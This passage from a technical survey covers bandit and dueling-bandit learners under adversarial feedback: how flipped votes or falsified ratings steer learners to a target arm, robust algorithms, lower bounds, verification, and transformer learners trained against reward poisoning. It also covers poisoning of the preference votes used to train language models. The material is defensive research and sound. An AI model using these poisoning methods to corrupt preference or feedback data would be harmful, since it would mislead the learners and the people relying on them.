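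Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, show that RUCB's vulnerability isn't unusual. To reverse a duel with gap Δ, an attacker flips a share 2Δ of the votes. The learner runs the duel about log T/Δ² times, so the attacker flips on the order of log T/Δ votes in total. They construct such an attack against four standard dueling learners and show that each then has regret proportional to T. Two of the four permanently drop arms that lose too often, so the attacker can stop once the learner has dropped the best arm.

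Their attacker needs to know Δ. *Dueling Bandit* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does not. Whenever RUCB compares the target with a rival, this attacker draws a result at random from a distribution that favours the target, and flips the real vote if it differs. Because it doesn't know Δ, it makes more flips than necessary, sometimes turning a real win for the target into a loss. Giving C a 70 per cent win rate over A this way takes 58 flips per 100 duels instead of 40. Even so, order K log T flips make RUCB choose the target in all but order K² log T rounds.

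Lyu and colleagues simulated ten arms for 500,000 rounds. The attacker's target was the weakest arm, and the attack raised its win rate against the best arm from 5 per cent to 95 per cent. The number of flips grew like log T, as the theorem predicts. The learner's regret, which counts one for each wrong arm in a duel, rose by about two per round, so both places in the duel went to inferior arms nearly every time.

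This attack would also be hard to detect. The altered votes have exactly the same distribution as honest votes from people who prefer the target, and the target's win rate is steady from the first duel. So the homogeneity test of Wang and colleagues, which looks for arms whose ratings shift over time, would flag this data no more often than it flags honest data.

### Learners that tolerate some flips

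Agarwal and colleagues designed a dueling learner that keeps its regret low if the number of flips is limited. It works in long blocks of rounds, or epochs:

1. The learner keeps one arm, the anchor, as its current guess at the Condorcet winner. In each round it compares the anchor with an arm drawn at random.
2. If the drawn arm has won most of its duels with the anchor so far, it becomes the new anchor.
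3. At the end of the epoch, the learner estimates each arm's gap using the votes from that epoch only.
4. In the next epoch, it draws each arm with a frequency proportional to 1/(estimated gap)². The minimum length of an epoch quadruples each time.

The learner never eliminates an arm, so A can recover from a bad start. False votes affect the frequencies mainly in the following epoch, and because epochs keep getting longer, a fixed number of flips makes up a shrinking share of them. The random draw also forces the attacker to flip more votes, because in the corruption model that Agarwal and colleagues use, the flips come before the draw. To keep A losing to C, the attacker would have to flip that result even on days when the assistant asked about a different pair.

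Flips add at most order K²C/Δ_min to the regret, where C now counts only the flips in duels that involve the Condorcet winner and Δ_min is the smallest gap. Flips in other duels add nothing, and the learner doesn't need to know C. But the constants in the proof are very large. For three venues and an error probability of 0.05, the first epoch would last more than 300,000 days, so a real office would never reach the second. Agarwal and colleagues ran no experiments to see how much smaller the constants could be.

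They also prove that every learner must lose an amount proportional to C. Suppose venue A truly wins 70 per cent of its duels with venue C over 100 days, and the adversary flips 40 votes. The votes then look exactly like honest votes from an office that prefers venue C by the same margin. The learner fills 200 places in those 100 duels, and whichever venue it puts in a place is wrong for one of the two offices. In at least one office, 100 or more places are therefore wrong, which gives a regret of at least 20, or half a point per flip. A learner that does well in the honest office must therefore do badly in the office where the adversary flipped votes.

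Saha and Gaillard closed the wide gap between this lower bound and the learner's K²C/Δ_min with a much simpler method. They run two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Each copy picks one of the two arms and receives a loss of 1 if its arm lost the duel and 0 if it won. Every duel has one loser, so the two losses sum to 1 each round, whereas a copy that always picked the Condorcet winner would lose at most half the time on average. The dueling learner's regret, in the halved version, is therefore the average regret of the two copies.

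UCB would not be a safe choice for the copies, because the value of picking A is not fixed. It depends on what the other copy picks, which changes as both copies learn. Saha and Gaillard use an adversarial bandit algorithm that also has logarithmic regret when one arm is consistently best. To this algorithm, flipped votes are just another sequence of losses. They can make the recorded regret differ from the true regret by at most C, and the proof has to allow for this twice. The expected regret is at most

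(sum over the other arms of (4 log T + 12)/Δ_k) + 4 log T + 1/Δ_min + 1.5√K + 8 + 2C.

For the office, this is about 1,085 over 1,000,000 rounds, plus 2 for each flip, while picking at random would lose 100,000. Over 10,000 rounds it is 790, not much better than the 1,000 lost by picking at random. Forty flips add at most 80, whereas the corresponding term for Agarwal and colleagues' learner is 3,600 before constants.

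Saha and Gaillard tested their learner against RUCB and three others on problems with ten arms, flipping each vote with a probability of 20 or 40 per cent. All the learners did much worse than with honest votes, but theirs did best throughout. These tests concern noise more than manipulation, because random flips shrink A's lead over C without reversing it. A's win rate falls from 70 to 62 per cent when 20 per cent of votes are flipped, and to 54 per cent when 40 per cent are. An attacker who flips only A's wins can erase that lead by changing 20 per cent of the votes between the two.

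### Giving surprising comparisons less weight

The two learners above rely on the corruption model. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) considers the attack model, in which the adversary sees both the pair and the true vote. One intended use is training language models on people's choices between answers, where there are too many options to treat each as a separate arm. The learner therefore predicts each option's reward from d features, as in a linear bandit. A link function, such as the logistic curve, converts the difference between two options' rewards into the probability that one beats the other.

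The learner estimates the features' weights by maximum likelihood, which means that it looks for the weights under which the recorded votes are most probable. Votes differ in how far they can move this estimate. If z is the difference between the two options' features, the leverage of a vote is roughly

u = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z),

where Σ is a matrix that grows as the learner sees more comparisons of the same kind. An early vote has a large u, and the thousandth vote on the same pair has a small one. An attacker who sees the pair first would naturally save the flips for votes with a large u.

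To prevent this, Di and colleagues multiply each vote's contribution to the likelihood by min{1, a/u}, where u is the vote's leverage and a is a constant. The weight times the leverage is then at most a, so one flip can shift the estimate by at most about a, and C flips by at most about aC, no matter when the attacker makes them. The learner sets a in proportion to 1/C, which keeps the total shift no larger than the error from ordinary noise. It then picks the pair with the highest total of estimated rewards and an uncertainty bonus, as UCB would.

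Suppose the assistant compares only A and C, so it has a single number to learn, and the rewards differ by at most 1. If it allows for 10 flips, the formula gives the first vote a weight of about 0.23, and votes count fully after about 155 duels. If it allows for 100 flips, the first vote has a weight of only 0.02, and votes do not count fully until about 19,500 duels, so honest people's early votes have almost no effect either.

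The regret is at most of order (d√T + dC)/κ, ignoring logarithms, where κ is the smallest slope of the link function. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no learner can improve on the dependence on C without further assumptions. The slope matters because votes on a lopsided pair reveal little about the size of the difference. For the logistic curve, κ is 0.105 if rewards can differ by up to 2, but only 0.0025 if they can differ by up to 6. A second version of the learner estimates the slope for each pair and removes κ from the √T term, but it cannot remove κ from the C term because an attacker who sees the pair can wait to flip votes where the slope is smallest.

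To set a, the learner must know C or guess an upper limit. If the true number of flips exceeds the guess, the theorem gives no useful protection. A guess of about √T, or 100 flips in 10,000 rounds, does not change the order of the regret on honest data. Di and colleagues cite a proof for related bandits that, in the attack model, a learner with near-optimal regret on honest data cannot keep its regret below order T once the corruption reaches order √T. Saha and Gaillard get an additive 2C without knowing C, but their result depends on the adversary moving first.

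In experiments on synthetic data, the weighted learner had lower regret than existing dueling algorithms under several types of adversarial feedback. Those algorithms were designed for honest votes or a weaker adversary, so the comparison supports the weighting but does not show how the learner would perform with real voters.

### More recent work

Lyu and colleagues also propose a defence, which adds a term to RUCB's upper bounds to allow for flips. An attacker limited to F flips can shift the win rate of a pair with N duels by up to F/N. The added term is αF√(log t)/(K²N), and the stated regret is of order K² log T + F√(log T).

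The division by K² limits the regret that the defence adds, but it also makes the allowance too small for any realistic period. In the office, with α at 0.6, the allowance on day 10,000 covers only a fifth of the possible shift. It covers the whole shift only after exp(K⁴/α²) rounds, which for three venues is a number with 98 digits. The full regret bound includes twice that number. In simulations over 500,000 rounds, with a budget of about 7,000 flips, the regret grew more slowly than T, but the proof doesn't explain why.

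*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) covers options that vary continuously, such as a price, where the learner compares its current choice with a nearby one. A setting α, between 0 and 1/4, controls how far apart the two are. The learner tolerates more corruption when α is lower, but its regret over T rounds can then be of order T^(1−α) even if every vote is honest. For 10,000 rounds, T^(1−α) is 1,000 when α is 1/4 and about 3,200 when α is 1/8.

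*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) extends the lower bound of Di and colleagues to votes that arrive late. The dC/κ term for flips remains, and delays add a separate term instead of multiplying it. An adversary who controls the delays does the most harm by concentrating them. For example, holding back every vote from the first 100 days until day 100 takes about 5,000 vote-days of delay and leaves the learner with no feedback during that time.

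### Whether votes are safer than ratings

Votes are little safer than numerical ratings against an attacker who can alter feedback in transit. The attacker can no longer report a rating of −1.4, but still needs to flip only on the order of log T votes against a learner such as RUCB, and each flipped vote looks like an ordinary one.

Votes are more effective at limiting people who exaggerate their own preferences. Four of the ten colleagues prefer B to A. If they rated A at 0 and B at 1, they would lower A's average by 0.10 and raise B's by 0.10, and B would overtake A. In a duel between A and B, they already vote for B and can't exaggerate further, so A still wins 60 per cent. The protection is weaker under the Borda rule, where two of A's six supporters could make A the winner by pretending to prefer C to B.

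The drawback of this feedback is that the assistant no longer learns how strongly each person prefers one option to the other. Suppose the six people who rate A at 1.0 liked it only slightly more than B, and rated it 0.6. The votes would not change and A would still be the Condorcet winner, but its average rating would be 0.46, well below B's 0.6.

Models like the one Di and colleagues use infer the strength of preferences from votes by assuming that larger differences in reward produce more lopsided results. This works if votes are split because people are unsure, but in the office they are split because people disagree. All ten people there prefer B to C, so the model would put B as far above C as its limits allow, and A only moderately above C. By those ten people's own ratings, A is ahead of C by 0.3 and B by only 0.2.

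## Algorithms that tolerate a limited amount of false feedback

Ordinary bandit learners are easy to manipulate because they settle on an arm after only about log T samples. Lykouris and colleagues wanted a learner that keeps nearly logarithmic regret when feedback is honest and incurs additional regret only in proportion to the amount of false feedback. Several algorithms now achieve this if the adversary must fix the false ratings before the learner picks an arm, but no algorithm can if the adversary sees the pick first.

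Most of these algorithms need more rounds than a single office has, so the figures below are for a lunch app that serves many offices and recommends one of the same three venues in each of 100,000 rounds. The true means are still 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the noise in a group's average rating is still 0.1. C on its own means the corruption budget, and the third venue is always written "venue C".

### Why a few early ratings decide everything

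Active arm elimination is a close relative of UCB that tries all the arms in turn and permanently drops those that look inferior. For the app, it can draw an interval of 0.57/√n on either side of a venue's average after n visits, and drop a venue once its whole interval is below another venue's. (The formula is σ√(2 log(2KT/δ)/n), with δ = 0.05.)

With honest ratings, the learner drops venue C after 15 visits and B after 131, and recommends A from then on. Its total loss is about 18 points.

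If an attacker replaces the first nine ratings of both A and B with zeros, venue C's average is 0.4 higher than theirs, so the learner drops A and B after 27 rounds. The attacker has changed the ratings by 11.7 points, and the people who eat the lunches lose almost 30,000 points. UCB would eventually try A again, but this learner never does. The number of zeros needed grows only like log T.

### Wider intervals for a known budget

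If the learner knows that the total falsification will not exceed C, it can allow for the worst case. False feedback totalling C can shift an average of n ratings by at most C/n, so Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to the half-width of each interval. The best arm then survives with high probability, and the regret is at most of order

sum over the inferior arms of (log(KT/δ) + C)/Δ_i,

where Δ_i is the gap between the best arm and arm i.

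Lykouris and colleagues remark that C need not be divided by the gap here. The learner must visit arm i about C/Δ_i extra times before it can drop the arm, and each visit loses Δ_i, so the extra loss is about C per arm. Wang, Zuo and colleagues prove the tighter bound in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024). In their bound, the logarithmic terms are still divided by Δ_i, but the budget adds only KC.

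This protection increases the learner's losses even when nobody attacks. With a budget of 100 points, the app needs 2,581 visits to drop B and 773 to drop venue C, and it loses about 490 points when all ratings are honest. An attacker who uses all 100 points to lower A's ratings can raise the loss to about 700.

### A race between fast and slow learners

To avoid most of that extra regret when no feedback is false, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the elimination algorithm. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. Each copy keeps its own records. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too, but not the other way round. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner picks any arm the slow copy still has.

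The slow copy tolerates false ratings because the learner uses it in so few rounds. The adversary has to choose the false ratings without knowing which copy the learner will use, so only about 1/C of the falsification reaches the slow copy. On average that is one point, however large C is. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the amount reaching the slow copy is at most ln(1/δ) + 3, which is about 6 points for δ = 0.05. The slow copy's confidence intervals can therefore be only slightly wider than usual.

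On honest data, the regret is at most about double that of ordinary elimination, apart from constants. On falsified data, it is at most of order

K × C × (sum of 1/Δ_i over the inferior arms) × (log(KT/δ))².

The budget now multiplies the other terms because the fast copy can make C mistakes for every round in which the slow copy learns something. Suppose the app's slow copy allows for 6 points. It needs about 727 rounds of its own to drop both inferior venues, which takes about 72,700 rounds overall because it gets one round in a hundred. Meanwhile, an attacker who has corrupted the fast copy's estimates can keep the app at venue C for the first 21,900 rounds. If the app then chooses B until the slow copy drops it, the total loss is about 11,600 points.

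| Learner | Loss on honest ratings | Loss under an attack of up to 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elimination | 18 | 30,000 |
| Intervals widened for 100 points | 490 | 700 |
| Fast and slow copies | 72 | 11,600 |

These figures don't account for chance variation in the averages. They show that the race is the better choice for an operator who thinks an attack is unlikely, and that wider intervals are better for one who expects an attack.

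A learner that doesn't know C can run about log T copies and use copy number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Copy 7, which takes part in one round in 128, is the first that can withstand 100 points. An arm that any copy drops disappears from all the faster copies as well. The regret is at most of order

sum over the inferior arms of (KC log(KT/δ) + log T)/Δ_i × log(KT/δ).

With no falsification, the algorithm's regret is worse than UCB's by a factor of about log T. The falsification budget doesn't have to be guessed in advance, and the loss depends on how much falsification actually occurs.

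### Never dropping an arm for good

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, by Gupta, Koren and Talwar, replaces the multiplication by C with an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in lengthening epochs, like the dueling learner of Agarwal and colleagues. It uses one epoch's ratings to plan the next, in which it draws each arm at random with an expected number of picks of

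λ/(estimated gap)²,

where λ is a constant that depends on K, T and δ. The estimated gap in epoch m cannot go below 2^(−m), which limits how often BARBAR draws any arm.

As with the dueling learner, a poor-looking arm can recover, because it still gets at least λ picks in every epoch. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

KC + (sum of 1/Δ_i over the inferior arms) × log T × log((K/δ) log T).

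In the hardest problems with honest feedback, where every gap is about √(K/T), BARBAR can tolerate a corruption level of about √(T/K), or about 180 points for the app's K and T, with almost no increase in regret. In the same problems, the bound of Lykouris and colleagues already gets worse with a budget of one point. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), bounds that add a multiple of C to the regret term, instead of multiplying the term by C, have since become the standard benchmark.

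BARBAR's constants are too large to be practical for the app. With δ = 0.05, λ is about 9,200, so the first epoch has about 27,600 rounds, in which BARBAR picks venues uniformly at random. For the second epoch, it sets a minimum of a half on its estimated gaps. None of the true gaps is that large, so it picks uniformly for another 110,000 rounds. Over 100,000 rounds the app would lose about 13,300 points, as much as if it learned nothing. Using BARBAR on this scale would mean choosing much smaller constants and giving up the proof.

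Gupta and colleagues also show where the factor K in KC comes from. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The adversary makes the good arm give 0 throughout one long epoch, using one point per round. All the arms now look equally good, so BARBAR draws each about C times in the next epoch. That epoch is K times as long as the previous one, and BARBAR spends nearly all of it on arms that give 0.

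KC can be replaced by C in several special cases, including when the learner knows C, the smallest gap or the best arm's true mean. The same is true when all the falsification occurs in the first C rounds. In that case, it is enough to run ordinary elimination and restart it each time the number of rounds doubles.

### Fixing the length of the epochs

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, removed the factor K in general. Their algorithm, BARBAT, fixes the epoch lengths in advance, so the adversary can't lengthen them. It picks most arms about as many times as BARBAR would and gives all the remaining rounds to the arm that did best in the previous epoch. If the adversary makes every arm look the same, the next epoch is still only about four times as long as the one before it.

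Trusting one arm this much could be expensive if the arm is a bad one. BARBAT therefore demands a smaller probability of error in each successive epoch, so that a mistake becomes less likely as its cost rises. The expected regret is at most of order

C + (sum of 1/Δ_i over the inferior arms) × log T × log(KT)

plus a term that depends on K and the smallest gap but not on T. BARBAT doesn't need to know C or T. Its constants are smaller than BARBAR's, but it too would pick the app's venues uniformly for all 100,000 rounds.

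### Tsallis-INF

Another way to withstand false feedback starts from adversarial bandit algorithms such as Exp3, whose regret guarantee is no better than order √T even when the rewards are honest. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) gives an algorithm that is optimal up to constants for both honest and adversarial rewards, and it doesn't need to be told which kind it is receiving.

Tsallis-INF keeps an estimate of each arm's total loss, where the loss in a round is 1 minus the reward. It observes only the arm it picks, so it divides that arm's loss by the probability of having picked it. If it picks an arm one time in ten, each observed loss counts ten times, and the estimate is right on average. In round t it picks arm i with probability

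w_i = 4/(η_t (L_i − x))²,

where L_i is arm i's estimated total loss, x is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, and η_t is a learning rate of 2/√t.

The algorithm therefore explores an arm less often the worse it is compared with the best arm. If an arm's average loss is higher than the best arm's by Δ, then after t rounds its L_i is higher by about Δt, and the algorithm picks it with probability of about 1/(1 + Δ√t)². In round 10,000, the app would pick venue B about 0.8 per cent of the time and venue C about 0.1 per cent. For large t the probability falls like 1/(Δ²t), much as under an ε-greedy schedule of c/t, but the algorithm sets the constant from the data, so nobody has to guess the smallest gap.

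Hu and Chen list the regret of Tsallis-INF under corruption as order C plus the sum of (log T)/Δ_i, which is better than BARBAT's bound by a logarithmic factor. But Tsallis-INF must solve a small optimisation problem in every round, and Hu and Chen say such methods are hard to extend to learners that work in batches or in teams.

Zimmert and Seldin also tested their algorithm, Tsallis-INF, in simulations. When average losses were near one half, it did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB1 and Exp3. They then moved the arms' means up and down together, keeping the gaps between them constant. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret on some of these problems, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic. This shows how much the standard learners rely on stable rewards, although the shifts were not attempts to promote a target.

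### Why some loss is unavoidable

No learner can avoid a loss proportional to C, even if it knows C. Gupta and colleagues prove this with two arms that always pay 0 and 1. In each round the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. The arms then look identical, so the learner can only guess. On average, the learner loses half a point a round, and the adversary falsifies the rewards by half a point a round. If the adversary does this for the first 2C rounds, the learner loses about C. BARBAT and Tsallis-INF therefore have the best possible dependence on C, up to constant factors.

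Exp3's guarantee of a shortfall of order √T, however much falsification there is, is consistent with this limit because it counts the false rewards. When the adversary swaps the rewards, Exp3's losses in honest rounds are balanced by gains in the swapped ones, which don't benefit the people the learner serves. In click fraud, for example, a bot may repeatedly trigger an advertisement without clicking on it, to make a competitor's advertisement look better. Gupta and colleagues argue that in such cases a learner should be judged only on its honest rewards.

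Lykouris and colleagues prove that learning quickly from honest rewards leaves a learner vulnerable to false ones. If its regret is of order log T/Δ on all honest two-armed problems, then for certain corruption budgets C that grow like a power of T, some adversary can cause regret of at least order C with constant probability, even when the false rewards are included in the regret. Such a learner goes through long periods in which it rarely samples the arm that looks worse. An adversary who falsifies every reward before one of these periods can make the better arm look worse, and the learner will not find out for a long time.

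### When the adversary sees the pick first

BARBAR, BARBAT, Tsallis-INF and the race between copies all defend against false feedback by picking at random. This defense fails in the attack model because the adversary can wait until the learner picks A and then lower A's rating.

In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) explain why this is so damaging to algorithms like Tsallis-INF. Suppose the app picks A with probability 0.01 and receives a rating of 0.7, which the attacker changes to 0. The learner divides the extra loss of 0.7 by 0.01, which adds 70 points too many to A's estimated total loss. An adversary who had to move first would need to lower A's rating by 0.7 in about 100 rounds, a total change of 70 points, to have the same effect.

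Widened intervals don't depend on random picks, so they still work. Wang and colleagues prove that elimination with a known budget has regret of order

(sum of log T/Δ_i over the inferior arms) + KC

in both models. They also prove that in the attack model no learner can avoid the KC.

The proof uses K arms, one of which pays a small reward ε while the others pay nothing. Whenever the learner picks the good arm, the attacker changes its reward to 0. With ten arms, ε = 0.1 and a budget of 100 points, the attacker can hide the good arm for 1,000 picks. After 5,000 rounds, at least five arms must have been picked fewer than 1,000 times. If the good arm is among them, the learner has seen only zeros and has lost 0.1 in each of at least 4,000 rounds. That is a loss of at least 400 points, or four for every point the attacker spent. In the corruption model, the adversary would have to lower the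 good arm's reward in every round, so the 100 points would run out after 1,000 rounds.

The difference is larger when the learner doesn't know C. Wang and colleagues give an elimination algorithm whose phases double in length while its assumed budget shrinks. For the app, it would allow for about 105 points in each of the short phases that make up the first 1,500 rounds, and for only 2 points in a phase that starts around round 49,000. Its regret is at most of order

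√(KT) + KC²,

ignoring logarithms. For 100 false points, KC is 300 and KC² is 30,000.

The C² term in the bound arises roughly as follows. The assumed budget falls below the true C once each arm gets about T/C visits in a phase. False ratings totalling C can then shift an arm's average by about C²/T, so the learner may drop the best arm and keep one that is worse by that much. The learner then loses about C² in reward over T rounds. The proved bound has an additional factor of K.

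### Low regret makes an attack cheap

The squared term reflects a limit that other algorithms share. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a learner's regret on honest feedback is at most R, an attacker who sees the learner's picks can force regret proportional to T with a budget of 2R. The paper studies linear bandits, but the proof requires only two arms.

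The proof uses the oracle attack again. Suppose only A and B are available, and A is truly better by 0.1. The attacker lowers A's rating by 0.2 whenever the learner picks it, so A looks 0.1 worse than B. The learner's guarantee then limits it to at most R/0.1 picks of A, so the changes total at most 2R. In every other round, the learner picks B, the worse option.

An attack of order log T is therefore enough against a learner with logarithmic regret. For a fixed number of arms, an attack of order √T is enough against a learner with the best possible worst-case guarantee. A learner that knows the largest possible C still faces this trade-off, because widening its intervals for a large budget also gives it large regret on honest feedback. The exploration schedules for ε-greedy involved the same trade-off.

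Bogunovic and colleagues also give learners that come close to these limits. If the learner knows C, the regret is at most of order

√(dT log(k/δ)) + d^(3/2) C log T,

where d is the number of features and k is the number of arms. If it doesn't, the bound has an additional C², and guarantees nothing once C reaches about √T. For the app's 100,000 rounds, √T is about 316 points.

A learner can withstand more than √T of falsification if it accepts a worse guarantee when feedback is honest. Wang and colleagues run about log T copies of widened elimination, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and use another bandit algorithm to choose among them. One version has regret of at most order √(KC) × T^(2/3). This bound is still informative when C is well above √T, as long as C is below about T^(2/3)/K, but it is of order T^(2/3) even when little feedback is falsified. Ignoring K, the version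 with KC² has the better guarantee when C is below about T^(4/9), which is 167 points for the app.

A simple greedy learner seems to be protected without an added defence when it serves people whose features vary enough, such as diners with different tastes. Bogunovic and colleagues show that the learner tolerates attacks in this setting, even without knowing C, because the variety among people leads it to explore. This would not help an app that recommends the same venue to everybody.

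More recent papers give better guarantees for linear bandits. Di and Gu allow the uncorrupted rewards to change arbitrarily and let the attacker alter each reward after seeing which arm the learner picked. When the attacker's budget C is known, their algorithm has regret of order √(dT log K) + dC, ignoring other logarithmic factors, where K is the number of arms. The first term matches the best known bound without corruption, and the second matches the lower bound for corruption.

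*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that yes-or-no feedback is easier to corrupt when honest answers are rarely "yes". An attacker can hide every "yes" for a long time, because each replacement uses one unit of corruption and there are few to replace. If the probability of a "yes" is p and the total corruption is C, the regret can be of order C/p. For p = 0.01, the proof gives at least 2.3 points of regret per unit of corruption, with probability at least 3/4.

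### What it takes to force a linear loss

We can use these results to compare how much false feedback an adversary needs to make a learner's regret grow in proportion to T. The last column gives the expression's value for the app, without the constants and logarithms that the theory leaves out.

| Learner | Adversary | Order of falsification needed | For K = 3 and T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, ratings of any size | Sees the pick | √(log T) | 3 |
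| UCB, ratings from 0 to 1 | Sees the pick | log T | 12 |
| Elimination in phases, C unknown | Sees the pick | Between √(T/K) and √(KT) | 180 to 550 |
| BARBAR | Moves first | T/K | 33,000 |
| BARBAT or Tsallis-INF | Moves first | T | 100,000 |

The first row is Zuo's result, which requires ratings far below zero. The second is from Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021). *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* proves that when ratings stay between 0 and 1, UCB tries every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever ratings it receives, once t is large enough. In 100,000 rounds it would try A at least eleven times even if every rating of A were zero. An attacker must keep falsifying the ratings from those trials, so the total falsification has to grow at least about as fast as log T. An attacker can succeed with a total of that order by replacing all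 the rivals' ratings with zeros.

The other rows follow from the regret bounds. A bound of √(KT) + KC² stops guaranteeing anything useful when KC² is as large as T, which happens when C reaches √(T/K). From that point the bound no longer rules out linear regret, but linear regret is not certain. If the learner's regret under honest feedback is of order √(KT), the argument of Bogunovic and colleagues shows that an attack of that order, which is larger than √(T/K), is sure to be enough to cause linear regret.

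The KC term in BARBAR's bound reaches T when C is T/K, and the example with the worthless arms shows that its regret can be that large. BARBAT's bound reaches order T only when C is of order T, so an adversary who moves first must falsify a fixed share of all the feedback. None of these algorithms is designed for that much false feedback, but a single stakeholder can produce it by lying in every round.

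Because of the gap between the third row and the last two, an operator most needs to know whether a manipulator chooses false ratings before or after seeing the app's pick. An outsider who can read and rewrite ratings in transit sees the pick first, as does a diner who rates lunch after eating it. The corruption model fits someone who must prepare fake reviews for several venues before knowing which one the app will recommend.

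### Paying to verify some of the ratings

The limits above all assume that the learner cannot verify ratings. Rangi and colleagues let it obtain a verified reward in any round, through a secure channel or an audit. With an expected number of verifications of order log T, the learner recovers logarithmic regret no matter how much feedback the attacker falsifies. They also prove that any learner with optimal regret needs at least that order of verifications.

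This works because the learner can base its decisions on verified ratings alone. If the app ran ordinary elimination on verified ratings, it would need to verify 131 each for venues A and B and 15 for venue C, a total of 277 out of 100,000. The loss would be about 18 points, the same as without an attack. The simplest method of Rangi and colleagues explores with verified rewards and then commits to one arm. Its exploration may not end within T rounds, so they also give a version of UCB that avoids this problem.

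A strict limit on verification changes the result. If the learner may verify only B rewards in total, and the attacker has no limit, Rangi and colleagues show that full recovery is impossible unless B grows in proportion to T. When the attacker also has a budget and must move first, they combine verification with BARBAR and obtain regret of at most order

min{C, T/√B},

ignoring logarithms. By verifying 10,000 of its 100,000 ratings, the app could limit its loss to the order of 1,000 points, even if the adversary spent far more than that. Whether a limited number of verifications can help against an attacker who sees the pick was still an open question.

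When feedback expresses a preference, neither a secure channel nor an audit can show that the diner meant the rating. A secure channel does show that the rating reached the app as the diner entered it, which defeats Alice. An audit can show that the diner exists and ate at the venue, which defeats fake accounts.

### Learners trained against poisoning

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a robust rule instead of designing one by hand. Their learner is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It reads its past picks and rewards and chooses the next arm. They first trained it on many random bandit problems, showing it the best arm in each. They then trained it further on 200 problems at once, each with its own attacker, while the attackers learned to do more damage.

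Each problem lasted 500 steps and had five arms, with true means drawn at random between 0 and 1 and noise of 0.3. In a random 40 per cent of steps, an attacker could alter the reward by adding a fixed amount that depended on the arm. The next table gives the regret over the 500 steps. In the second column, each learner faces attackers trained specifically against it.

| Learner | Own attacker | Honest rewards |
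|---|---|---|
| Transformer with training against attackers | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| Transformer without it | 59.4 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 8.7 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 82.5 | 15.8 |

Picking at random would lose about 167. One of the two robust algorithms in the comparison was UCB with trimmed averages, which ignores each arm's highest and lowest ratings. It did hardly better than plain UCB. Sasnauskas and colleagues did not test the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, noting that such work usually lacks practical implementations or experiments.

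The trained learner does well against an amount of falsification for which the theorems give no guarantee. The attackers' budget allowed shifts of about 1.3 on every arm, so poisoning 200 of the 500 rounds could shift rewards by about 270 points in total. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because these attackers were much more restricted than those in the proofs. They could not choose which steps to poison, and 60 per cent of each arm's rewards stayed honest on average. The learner also had experience of honest problems, which Sasnauskas and colleagues give as one reason for its success.

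The protection was weaker against unfamiliar attacks. When the attacker was itself a transformer that adapted to the learner's behaviour, the regret of a learner trained only against fixed shifts rose to 88. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37 but raised regret on honest rewards to about 21. When the shifts were random, the trained learner had a regret of 39, slightly worse than ordinary Thompson sampling's 34.

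Training also requires correct answers, which in the experiments came from an oracle that told the learner which arm was best. When Sasnauskas and colleagues had the oracle name the second-best arm instead in 30 per cent of steps, the regret under attack rose from 24 to 41. A designer who trained such a learner to combine people's preferences would need many example groups whose true preferences were already known.

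## When one party misreports in every round

Guarantees stated in terms of a corruption budget C suit an attacker who stops or runs out of resources, but they offer little protection against a party who misreports in every round, such as a colleague who lies about their lunch preference every day.

Suppose one of the ten has a stake in B and always rates A at 0 and B at 1, while the other nine rate each venue at its true mean. A's average falls from 0.7 to 0.63 and B's rises from 0.6 to 0.64, so the assistant settles on B. The office then loses 0.1 a day while the lying continues.

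The liar lowers A's average by 0.07 each day, so the total corruption C is 0.07T, or 700 points over 10,000 days. Picking venues at random would lose about 1,333 points in that time. The KC term in BARBAR's regret bound, from *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, is 2,100 points before constants, and even a bound of just 2C would be 1,400. An assistant could therefore stay within these bounds without learning anything. Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) argue for this reason in *CRIMED* that regret bounds linear in C are unsuitable for large amounts of corruption.

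Three people who misreport can make the office choose a worse venue. If they always give venue C a 1 and the other two a 0, venue C averages 0.58, against 0.49 for A and 0.42 for B. The office then eats at venue C and loses 0.3 a day.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The assistant could instead combine the ten ratings using a median or a trimmed mean. The median is the middle rating, or the average of the middle two when the number of ratings is even. A trimmed mean drops the same number of ratings from each end and averages the rest. The next table assumes that every honest person rates each venue at its true mean.

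| Rule | A and B, one person lying for B | A and venue C, three people lying for venue C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63 and 0.64 | 0.49 and 0.58 |
| Median | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.70 and 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean, one rating dropped from each end | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.525 and 0.55 |
| Trimmed mean, three dropped from each end | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.70 and 0.40 |

The median protects A until five of the ten raters lie. Light trimming protects A against one liar but not three. Heavier trimming, which drops three ratings from each end, leaves only four of the ten ratings.

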